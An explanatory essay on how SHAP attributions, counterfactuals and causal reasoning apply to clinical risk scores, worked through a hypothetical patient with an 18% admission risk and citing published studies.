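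Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division with three attractive properties. The contributions plus the average score add up exactly to the patient's score. A missing input gets zero. If developers change the model so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution doesn't fall. These properties are a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an arbitrary division. But the proof takes v as given, and a model usually can't run without a blood pressure value. Somebody has to decide what to substitute when that input is left out, and much of the trouble with SHAP comes from this decision.

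The choice of scale can also confuse people. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the contributions for one patient add up to −0.1915 on the probability scale, and the paper describes the patient's predicted risk as about 36% below the average patient's. Both figures can be right, because the first is an absolute difference of about 19 percentage points and the second is a relative difference. Similarly, the 58-year-old's risk is ten points above average and also more than double the average. A clinic that gives contributions in one form and the score in another will probably mislead someone.

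### Compared with whom?

Suppose the software compares the woman with patients at a heart clinic instead. Their average age is 70 and their average systolic blood pressure is 142, one in eight smokes, and 84% take a diuretic. Her contributions become −0.72 for age, +0.10 for blood pressure, +0.14 for smoking and +0.10 for the diuretic. Every contribution has changed, and the average is now 24%, but her score is still 18%. Depending on the comparison group, her doctor could truthfully say that the diuretic is the main reason her score is so high or that her youth is the main reason it is so low.

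*The Explanation Game* (2019) sensibly concludes that the comparison group should be chosen deliberately. It says that an attribution answers the question "why this score rather than that one?" and that the person asking should decide what "that one" is. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares each patient with an average healthy one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that the average over a whole dataset may not resemble any typical patient.

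The woman feels well and thinks 18% is absurd, so she may be comparing herself with other women of 58. If the software also compared her with them, age would contribute zero, because everyone in the group is the same age. She might then conclude that her age doesn't matter, though it affects her score as much as before. No single comparison group seems right for every purpose, but a list of stated factors is incomplete unless it names the group, because the factors explain how her score differs from that group's.

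### Inputs that go together

Suppose the records also contain an entry for ankle swelling, and the clinic ticks it for exactly those patients who take a diuretic. The developers could give the diuretic a coefficient of 0.625 and swelling a coefficient of zero, or give each of them 0.3125. Each patient would get the same score from both models, so the models would have identical discrimination and calibration, and testing on such patients could not show which was better. But SHAP, calculated as above, gives +0.50 for the diuretic and zero for swelling in the first model, and +0.25 for each in the second, so in the second model the diuretic ties with blood pressure instead of ranking above it.

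In real records, two entries rarely match perfectly, but they are often close. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when inputs are interchangeable in this way, equally good models will rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They report that rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and concerns inputs' importance to a model as a whole, so the 68% is not an estimate of how often one patient's list would change. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties as ties. In the woman's case, it might be simpler for the doctor to treat the diuretic and the swelling as one factor worth +0.50.

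Correlated inputs also require a choice between two versions of SHAP, which fill in blank inputs differently. The marginal version uses values from the whole comparison group, regardless of the patient's other inputs. The conditional version uses only values that fit the inputs already filled in. Once the woman's diuretic is filled in, the conditional version gives her swollen ankles, while the marginal version still tries normal ankles too.

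In the model that ignores swelling, the marginal version gives swelling zero credit. The conditional version splits the 0.50 equally, so the woman would hear that her swollen ankles raised her score, although the model never used them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index wasn't an input, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it is correlated with inputs the model did use.

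Chen and colleagues think the marginal and conditional versions each have their uses. In a test on loan data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal rankings than with the conditional ones. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional rankings were better at identifying those 40. The woman is asking what in her record produced her score, which is a question about the model, so the marginal version seems to be the right one for her.

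This method has a serious drawback, though. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that it tests the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a patient on a diuretic with normal ankles at a clinic that has no such patients. A complicated model has learned nothing about these people, but its predictions for them affect the explanation of a real patient's score. The paper describes work by other researchers who exploited this to make a discriminatory model look fair. The problem doesn't arise for a simple formula like the woman's, because a weighted sum applies the same weights to impossible patients as to real ones.

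Kumar and colleagues don't recommend the conditional version either. Adding a duplicate of one input can change the conditional contributions of the other inputs, even though the model gives every real patient the same score as before. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and says nobody should use the conditional version with correlated inputs, because it makes correlations look like effects. That advice is too strong for finding promising genes, but it seems right for a patient who will read the list as a description of the model. *GRANITE* (2026) uses a toy example to show that the two versions can disagree even about an input that enters the model as a plain weighted term.

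### What a contribution leaves out

The +0.25 contribution from the woman's blood pressure compares the output at 150 with an average over other patients, so she can't infer from it alone that a higher reading would have raised her score. In the four-term formula it would have, because the coefficient is positive. But a neural network's output could rise until 145 and fall after that, and blood pressure could still contribute +0.25.

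Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem. It covers every method that is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the average, and linear, meaning that in a model that simply adds up separate terms, each input's contribution depends on its own term alone. SHAP is both. The theorem needs two assumptions:

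1. The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the comparison group lie outside the range in question.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and to bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.

A rule might use the contribution alone to decide whether the score rises or falls as blood pressure goes up. The theorem shows that, for any such rule, the success rate on the rising model where it does worst and the success rate on the falling model where it does worst add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the patient and any chosen contribution, by adjusting how the model behaves far away from her.

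This is a worst-case result, and SHAP values still correctly measure the quantity they are defined to measure. The theorem doesn't cover weighted sums, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly, or yes-or-no inputs such as the diuretic, which have no values close to "yes". So it doesn't apply to the woman's formula, but it would apply to her blood pressure if the clinic replaced the formula with a neural network.

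To see whether the proof's result holds for real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets (five tables and three image collections). They tested whether SHAP values could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the slope near the example sometimes did much better on the tables, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. None of the tables held patient records, so the result may not carry over to clinical models, but the burden of proof is on anyone who reads SHAP values this way.

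Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. The doctor can enter a blood pressure of 140 instead of 150 and see how the score changes. This doesn't show whether lowering the woman's blood pressure would help her heart, which is a question about causes. For a thorough check of a fairly smooth model with ten inputs, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in an input matters.

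*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) shows how a doctor could misread SHAP contributions. A model predicts heart disease in a 43-year-old, and SHAP gives his age a contribution of −0.22. The doctor plots the contributions of age for many patients, sees that they rise with age, and naturally concludes that this patient would score higher if he were older. But in one of the paper's examples, a patient's score falls when only his age increases. This can happen because his age also affects the contributions of his other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those effects.

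The doctor's reading is safe only when the model is additive, which means that each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. Günther and colleagues propose that software should come with an "explanation card" showing how far the predictions for the 50 most similar patients could move if their age changed. If the range is too wide, the card warns the doctor not to read the plot as describing the model's behavior. The group's earlier paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), proves a more general result. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be, and shows that for decision trees in general, SHAP is not informative.

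### Different lists for the same patient

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every possible set of inputs. Four inputs have 16 sets, but 80 have about 10²⁴, so for models with many inputs the software usually uses a random sample of sets, and often a random sample of comparison patients too. Two runs can therefore produce different lists of factors for the same patient. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused. One run attributed the refusal to the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another run on the same model and application attributed it to her savings, checking account and credit history.

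Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person in four datasets, using 100 comparison people each time. For a neural network on diabetes records, the three leading factors differed between two runs by more than the study's reference level in 30% of comparisons, but the factor that led overall stayed first about 96% of the time. On one large set of credit data, the leading factor differed in 43% of comparisons. A doctor who names only the top factor may therefore be naming a fairly stable one, but she would have to run the software several times to find out.

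A stable list of factors isn't enough either. Summarizing the comparison group by a few clusters can make the lists steadier, but in Hwang and colleagues' tests on that credit data, the leading factors then usually differed noticeably from those calculated with the full group. High confidence in the prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation.

Different attribution methods disagree with each other more than different runs of SHAP do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four benchmarks and found that the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. It adds that many reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, such as a slope and a difference from an average, so nobody should expect their results to match. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it won't help a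 patient who was told first that smoking was the main factor in her score and then that it was her age. Switching to another model can also change the stated factors. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree and identifies the type of model as one cause of the differences between their explanations.

### A model that anyone can read

Cynthia Rudin, in a much-cited paper of 2019, proposes to avoid most of this by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions in the first place. Her argument goes roughly like this:

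1. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would itself be a model that does the same job, and nobody would need the black box.
2. So a separate explanation must be wrong for some people, and the people who receive it can't tell whether they are among them.
3. When the data consist of meaningful entries such as age and blood pressure, simple models can usually predict about as well as complicated ones.
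4. So developers should build an interpretable model, one whose whole calculation people can follow, unless they can show that it performs worse.

The second step is a bit hasty, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. SHAP values are a correct answer to a narrow question even when they don't reproduce the model. But people rarely ask that question, and the errors that Bilodeau and Günther describe come from treating the values as the answer to a broader one. Rudin's worry seems justified when applied to what people infer from an explanation.

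The third step matters most, and there is decent evidence for it in medicine. In 2019 Christodoulou, Van Calster and others reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. In comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no difference in discrimination on average. Machine learning did better only in comparisons with a high risk of bias. The review is old by the standards of machine learning, and one method may still do better in particular cases even if the average difference is zero. For any particular score, the only fair test is to build both kinds of model on the same patients and test them on the same new patients.

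Nobody can write a short formula that finds a tumour in a scan from the brightness of a million pixels. Even with ordinary records, Günther and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a fully additive model, because some factors matter only in combination. A developer can add a term for one combination and keep the formula readable, but adding hundreds of such terms would make it unreadable.

The woman's model is about as readable as a model gets. With the numbers in the table, the whole of it is

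log(p / (1 − p)) = −7.65 + 0.06 × age + 0.0125 × blood pressure + 0.16 × smoker + 0.625 × diuretic

The calculation involves no sampling, and it is clear how a higher blood pressure would change the score. But two of the earlier problems remain. Her doctor still has to choose a comparison group to say which factor mattered most in her case. And if ankle swelling always accompanies the diuretic, the developers' choice of coefficients is still arbitrary, though everyone can now see what they chose.

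### When a language model writes the explanation

Few patients want a table of log-odds, so a clinic could ask a language model to rewrite the stated factors as a paragraph in plain English. Unlike the arguments in Muralidharan and colleagues' proposed system, this paragraph has to match the risk model, and fluent text can differ from the model without anyone noticing.

A language model explaining a risk score may invent inputs. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) asked GPT-4 ten times to list the 21 inputs to QRisk3, a British score for cardiovascular disease. It left out at least one input every time, and in nine of the ten answers it added inputs that the score doesn't use, such as asthma and polycystic ovary syndrome. These mistakes are worse because they are believable. Newer models may well list the inputs correctly,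 but no language model can determine a patient's score without running the calculation.

Imrie and colleagues therefore connected GPT-4 to QRisk3 itself, the paper describing it and the British guidelines. With these tools, it answered 126 of 127 questions correctly, compared with 56 without them, and users could see which tool an answer came from. This is strong evidence for letting the language model look things up, but weaker evidence about SHAP, because they give only examples of SHAP values turned into prose, from a separate system, and don't measure how closely the prose matches the values. In one example they write, in nearly these words, that a patient's age and family history primarily caused the estimated risk of 4.2%. SHAP had shown only that those inputs raised the model's output, but a patient could easily take the sentence as a claim about her body.

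The text can also add medical claims that aren't in the attribution. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) sends the SHAP values from a model of liver disease to a language model, which writes the explanation. The text for one blood test says that its contribution often relates to alcohol use or bile duct problems. A patient who doesn't drink might take this as an accusation. It may be reasonable background on the test, but neither the liver disease model nor SHAP identified why the patient's result was high.

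Suppose the woman reads, "Your diuretic is the main reason your score is above average, which suggests that your body is retaining fluid." Someone can check the first half against the table to see whether it names the right input, direction and order and leaves out nothing important. The second half isn't in the table. It could be true, but many people take diuretics for high blood pressure, so a doctor would have to check it against the rest of her file. Even a text that matches the table is only as faithful to the model as the table is. To test the table, someone has to change the inputs and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

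A further check seems worth making before any clinic uses such a system. A tester could give the language model a false list, in which smoking lowered the woman's score. A faithful text would include this odd result, perhaps with a warning that it looks like an error. If the language model writes that smoking raised her score, it is repeating common medical knowledge instead of reporting the list, and it would presumably do the same if the risk model were badly wrong.

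## Why stated factors are not a causal account

The diuretic has the largest number on the woman's list, so she may wonder whether to stop taking it. If her doctor changes that entry to "no", her score falls from 18% to about 11%. Changing "smoker" to "no" would lower it only to 16%.

But suppose another doctor prescribed the diuretic three years ago to treat ankle swelling caused by early heart failure. Stopping the drug would not improve her heart, and the fluid might come back, making a hospital stay more likely. She may even feel well partly because the drug is working.

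The same mistake is easy to make with real scores. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) give an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model gives a risk of 15%. With the tablets switched to "no" and everything else the same, it gives 11%. They warn that this is no reason for her to stop taking the tablets. People who take them often have earlier health problems that the model doesn't include.

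### The causes of a score and the causes of an illness

The diuretic entry is a cause of the woman's score, because changing the entry changes the score, but the causes of a hospital admission are in her body. Years of high blood pressure and smoking strain the heart, which makes an admission more likely. A strained heart also makes the ankles swell, which leads a doctor to prescribe a diuretic. The diuretic then removes fluid and makes an admission less likely.

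So the drug helps, but the people who take it are sicker to begin with. If the records don't mention strained hearts, a model can only pick up the net result. Here are some invented figures for 2,000 patients, showing how many went into hospital:

| | Takes a diuretic | Takes no diuretic |
|---|---|---|
| Strained heart | 60 of 300 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Heart not strained | 4 of 100 (4%) | 75 of 1,500 (5%) |
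| Everyone | 64 of 400 (16%) | 100 of 1,600 (6%) |

In both of the first two rows, the drug cuts the risk by a fifth. Yet overall, people on the drug go into hospital more than twice as often as people not on it, because three-quarters of those on the drug have strained hearts. A model that used only the diuretic entry would give a risk of 16% to everyone on the drug and 6% to everyone else. It would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who used it to guide treatment would conclude that diuretics are dangerous.

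Statisticians who follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl have a notation for the difference. P(admission | diuretic = no) is the risk among people who happen not to take the drug, which is 6%. P(admission | do(diuretic = no)) is the risk if somebody made everyone go without it. To find that, we take the risk without the drug in each of the first two rows and weight it by the number of patients in the row:

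(400 / 2,000) × 25% + (1,600 / 2,000) × 5% = 9%

The same calculation gives 7.2% if everyone took the drug. The drug therefore lowers the risk from 9% to 7.2%, although a simple comparison of the two groups seems to show that it raises the risk from 6% to 16%. We can only work this out because the table separates patients with strained hearts from the others, and the woman's model has no entry for heart strain.

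Epidemiologists call this problem confounding, which occurs when something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. It also distorts the size of real effects. High blood pressure does damage the heart, but *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026), a preprint using data from the Framingham study, estimates that a naive reading of the data exaggerates the benefit of treating high blood pressure by about 22%. People who have it often have other conditions that the tablets don't reverse. This is one preprint on one group of patients, and the figure could easily differ elsewhere.

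### Signs of a disease that has already begun

Some inputs predict a disease well because they are effects of it. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients. Its developers kept two of 20 candidate predictors, tumour site and the level of D-dimer in the blood. D-dimer is a protein that appears only after the clotting system has become active, so it is a sign of a clot and doesn't cause one. Removing it from the blood would presumably do nothing for the patient, but it is still a very good input for a model that identifies patients who need watching.

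The woman's diuretic may be a sign of this kind, pointing to undiagnosed heart disease. That would justify an ultrasound scan but not a change to her prescription.

Arnold and colleagues advise against even ranking the predictors in such a model, since the size and sign of each coefficient depend on which other predictors the developers included. This is good advice for a patient who wants to know what most affects her heart health, but it seems too strict for one who only wants to know what affected her score, because the formula behind it is fixed.

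### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can also hide a danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with a C-statistic of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another system in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

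This makes no medical sense, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients whose scores were low only because earlier hospitals had admitted similar patients.

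The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what other patterns the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe. So the researchers rejected the networks and used logistic regression. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

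Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. This model gives each of 46 characteristics its own curve and adds ten terms for pairs of characteristics. It ranked patients slightly better than the other methods they tried on those records. Asthma again appeared to protect people, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect a similar reason for those two. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a conference talk, the old networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

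Caruana and colleagues say that such models "incorrectly" learn that asthma lowers risk. One could also say that the models correctly estimated how likely a patient was to die given the care that hospitals were then providing, but the hospital needed to know how likely the patient was to die at home. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But if nearly all the patients with asthma got intensive treatment, the records contain very little about what happens to them without it, so somebody has to supply the new weight from medical judgement.

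The case is a good argument for readable models, but readability alone didn't reveal the problem. People noticed the asthma rule because they already knew it was absurd. The positive weight on the woman's diuretic looks sensible to anyone who knows that heart patients take diuretics, so reviewers could easily accept it, and it could still mislead her about the drug.

### When everyone in the data is already ill

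The choice of patients can also create a false effect. In several models built only from heart patients' records, obesity was associated with a lower risk of death. Van Geloven and colleagues say this should certainly not lead doctors to tell heart patients to gain weight.

The likely explanation is that obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so a heart patient who isn't obese probably has the disease for another reason, which may be more dangerous. Suppose obesity and one harmful gene were the only causes. Every non-obese patient in the data would then have the gene, while many of the obese patients would not. If the gene also made people more likely to die, obesity would look protective, but only because the developers had left out everyone without heart disease.

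Epidemiologists call a common effect of two causes a collider. Heart disease is the collider here. Selecting only patients who have it makes obesity correlate with the absence of the gene, even if the two are unrelated in the general population. If the developers of the woman's model had used only patients from a heart clinic, smoking could have had a negative coefficient for the same reason. Her doctor's software would then have correctly reported that smoking lowered her score.

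### The Table 2 fallacy

The first table in a medical paper usually describes the patients, and the second often lists how strongly each characteristic is associated with the outcome after adjusting for the others. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why it is a mistake to read every number in the second table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years:

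log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

In the example, age affects smoking, both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke, so β₁ is the whole effect of HIV. But β₂ is not the whole effect of smoking, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. For the same reason, β₃ leaves out any effect of age that acts through smoking or HIV.

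Now suppose that something the researchers didn't record, such as heavy drinking, makes people more likely to smoke and also causes strokes. β₁ is still a correct causal estimate, but β₂ now mixes the effects of smoking and drinking. β₃ is also wrong, because smoking is now a collider, a common effect of age and drinking, and holding it fixed creates a false link between them. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, concludes that the coefficients of the adjustment variables aren't worth reporting.

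Mistaking a model's risk factors for causes nearly affected public policy. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and so adjusted away some of the harm. Although the researchers had warned against reading the result causally, policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France came close to excluding smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

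A list of stated factors is in effect a Table 2 for one patient. The woman's model adds 0.06 for each year of age while holding blood pressure fixed, so that figure leaves out any harm age does by raising her blood pressure. SHAP takes the developers' model as given and divides its score among the factors. Even a fair division can't make the model's coefficients measure the same kind of effect.

### Changing an entry is not treating a patient

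A counterfactual explanation shows which different inputs would have given a different score. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations in 2017. In the usual version, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that moves the score to a chosen value. This is appealing because it seems to show patients what they could do.

Suppose the woman's clinic calls any score above 12% "high risk". Each of these changes would bring her below that:

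1. She takes no diuretic.
2. She is 49 instead of 58.
3. Her systolic blood pressure is 111 instead of 150.
4. She doesn't smoke, and her blood pressure is 124.

All four statements are true of the model, but following the first could put her in hospital, and the second is impossible to follow. The third, a blood pressure of 111, might be good or bad for her, depending on how she reached it. The fourth is sensible advice with or without a model. A program designed to change as few entries as possible might well suggest stopping the diuretic first.

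Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German clinicians, most of them cardiologists, counterfactual explanations from a prototype that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. One cardiologist thought the explanations showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another worried that somebody might give a blood transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment. A third clinician pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure. Six of the 15 at first mistook the alternative scenarios for one patient's results over time. This small interview study of a prototype can't show how often doctors would act on such explanations, but it does show that experienced clinicians can see the same explanations as a treatment plan or as potentially misleading.

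Haas and colleagues recommend limiting counterfactuals to feasible changes. That would rule out the suggestion that the woman become nine years younger, but not the suggestion that she stop taking a diuretic, which is feasible.

Real treatments also tend to change several entries at once. A second patient might be identical to the woman except that she takes no diuretic, so her score is 11%. Her doctor prescribes one, and her blood pressure falls from 150 to 140. The treatment has probably helped her, but her score rises to about 16% because the diuretic entry adds more than the lower blood pressure takes away.

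### Risk with the treatment and without it

To tell the woman what a new tablet would do, her doctor needs to know her risk if she takes it and her risk if she doesn't. Van Geloven and colleagues call these "potential risks". They call estimating them "prediction under interventions" and set out what a model needs to do it.

The developers first have to define the intervention. "Lower blood pressure" is too vague, because diet, a tablet and heavy blood loss all lower it but have very different effects on health. "This tablet, once a day for five years, starting now" is specific enough to study. The developers should also study patients whose treatment had not yet been decided, and record their characteristics before treatment starts.

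A causal account also requires a way to separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons for giving it. A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. But trials are often too small or too selective to give reliable figures for a particular kind of patient, and some participants stop taking their tablets. Developers who use ordinary medical records instead have to state their assumptions, above all that they have measured everything that affected both who got the treatment and the outcome.

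Arnold and colleagues illustrate the work involved in estimating a causal effect by asking how much chemotherapy raises the risk of blood clots. An analyst should adjust for age, sex, and the site and size of the tumour, because these affect both the choice of treatment and the risk of a clot. The analyst should not adjust for the platelet count, because chemotherapy affects the risk of a clot partly by changing that count. A person has to draw up the list of causes and effects before a computer can pick a suitable set of variables, and if the list is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

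Developers can't find the risk without treatment just by leaving out everyone who takes the drug. For the 75-year-old in New Zealand, this would again give about 11%, because the people not taking blood pressure tablets are mostly healthier than she is. Ignoring treatment altogether doesn't work either. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, doesn't account for people in its data who started statins later. A person may therefore get a low score because similar people received the treatment that the doctor is now thinking of withholding. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) proposes that developers state exactly which question about later treatment their risks answer.

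The woman's 18% could have the same defect. Suppose again that the new tablet prevents a quarter of admissions, and that a third of the patients like her in the records started taking it soon after the date of the prediction. If r is her risk without the tablet, then

18% = (2/3 × r) + (1/3 × 3/4 × r)

which makes r about 20%, and her risk with the tablet about 15%. These are the figures she needs in order to weigh a stay in hospital against five years of tablets. The calculation assumes that the people who started the tablet were no sicker than the rest, which is doubtful, since doctors tend to treat the patients they are worried about. The correction is small here, but for a treatment as effective as intensive care seems to have been for patients with asthma and pneumonia, it could be very large.

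### Accurate models that do harm

Using an accurate prediction model to decide who gets treated can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

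Suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 25% without it. Before the hospital adopts the model, everyone gets radiotherapy and the survival rates are 70% and 40%. Afterwards they are 70% and 25%. If the two groups are equally large, the model's C-statistic rises from 0.65 to 0.73, so an administrator who monitored only the ranking would think that the model was doing better than ever. (These figures are invented, like the hospital.)

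The reverse can happen at a clinic like the woman's, which treats people with high scores. If the treatment works, fewer of them go into hospital, and the model ranks patients less well than before because using it helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that both can happen. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to decide treatment was useless for those decisions, because it didn't change what happened to patients.

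The proofs use a setting simpler than a real clinic, in which patients differ in only one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. A model that changes no treatment may also still help a patient plan her life. But the results make it hard to treat continued accuracy as evidence that a model is helping. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare the health of patients whose doctors use the model with that of similar patients whose doctors don't.

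### How factors become "determinants"

Part of the confusion comes from ordinary medical vocabulary. Arnold and colleagues point out that "risk factor" can mean something that goes along with a disease or something that causes it. Reports of feature attributions sometimes use stronger words. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, trained models on data from 233 patients who had undergone weight-loss surgery and used SHAP to find which inputs mattered most. "Determinants" suggests that these inputs decide whether a patient recovers. Yet the researchers say in their methods that the design can't establish causality. Elsewhere they write of "model-attributed determinants", a more careful phrase but one that few patients would understand.

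The problem extends beyond the title to the main model, which uses the patient's current HbA1c, a measure of recent blood sugar, as one input. The researchers define remission as an HbA1c below 6.5% for at least three months without diabetes drugs. A current HbA1c of 8% doesn't cause a patient to miss remission, because a low reading is part of the definition. The researchers acknowledge that this model only classifies patients' current condition, and they build a separate one from information they consider suitable for prediction.

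*Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The method scores each factor by how often it appears in the rules that the model applied to a patient. Umbrico and colleagues describe this as inferring "causal correlations" between the inputs and the predictions. The phrase refers to the model, not the disease, so it isn't the error the woman would make about her diuretic. But counting how often a factor appears doesn't test how changing it would affect the prediction, and a hurried reader could easily mistake a high-scoring factor for a cause of the swelling. Two papers aren't enough to establish how common such wording is.

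"Your diuretic raised your score" is true, but it makes the drug sound harmful. The woman's doctor could instead say, "People who take a diuretic go into hospital more often, probably because many of them already have a heart problem. The score doesn't mean that the tablet is harming you, so please don't stop taking it."

### Which of her questions need a causal answer

If the woman asks what is making her ill or what would lower her risk, she needs a causal answer. The stated factors may suggest where to look, but the answer has to come from examinations, trials and knowledge of how the heart works. The question of why she should take the new tablet is also partly causal. Her doctor needs to know that it would prevent an admission for about five in every 100 people like her, and then has to ask whether that is worth it to her.

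When the patient asks what in her record produced the score, she needs to know what caused it inside the software. The doctor can find this out by changing the entries and running the model again, and "the diuretic" is a correct answer to that question.

The patient can have good reason to believe the 18% estimate without an explanation of what causes heart failure, provided that the model has been accurate for people like her under similar care. If she asks whether the clinic should use the score at all, the doctor would need evidence of how adopting it affected patients. A study of causes would not settle who is responsible for the score.

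## How far a risk score can be trusted for one person

The woman could object that the 18% is still about other people, and that nobody has told her which of them are like her.

### Which people are like her?

The model treats patients as alike if they have the same age, blood pressure, smoking status and diuretic entry. But this patient is also a woman, she feels well, and perhaps both her parents lived to 95. Each of these facts puts her in a different group with its own rate of hospital admissions, and the data alone don't determine which rate to use for her. This is called the reference class problem.

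*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates the problem with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students fail statistics. Either figure would be a reasonable estimate of his chance of failing. A better estimate would use both, but Dawid points out that how to combine them is far from obvious.

Matching a group more closely to one person makes the group smaller. Dawid gives the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. We could match Sam with people of his age and sex, then with those who also smoke, drink and exercise as much as he does, and so on until the group contains only Sam. There is little evidence that the death rate would settle at a stable value as details are added, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the groups become so small.

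People easily take a group's figure as their own. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, although she added that the risk differs for each woman. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

### Does she have a risk of her own?

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that truly individual risks don't exist, because choosing different predictors puts the person in a different group and therefore gives a different risk. Some philosophers, following Karl Popper, think that a single event can have a real probability of its own, much as a lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever swallows it. Dawid objects that this view offers little guidance on measuring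 such a tendency, except by going back to frequencies in groups. Others treat a probability as one person's degree of confidence, measured by the odds at which she would bet. The woman and her doctor could then have different probabilities for the same admission without either making a mistake.

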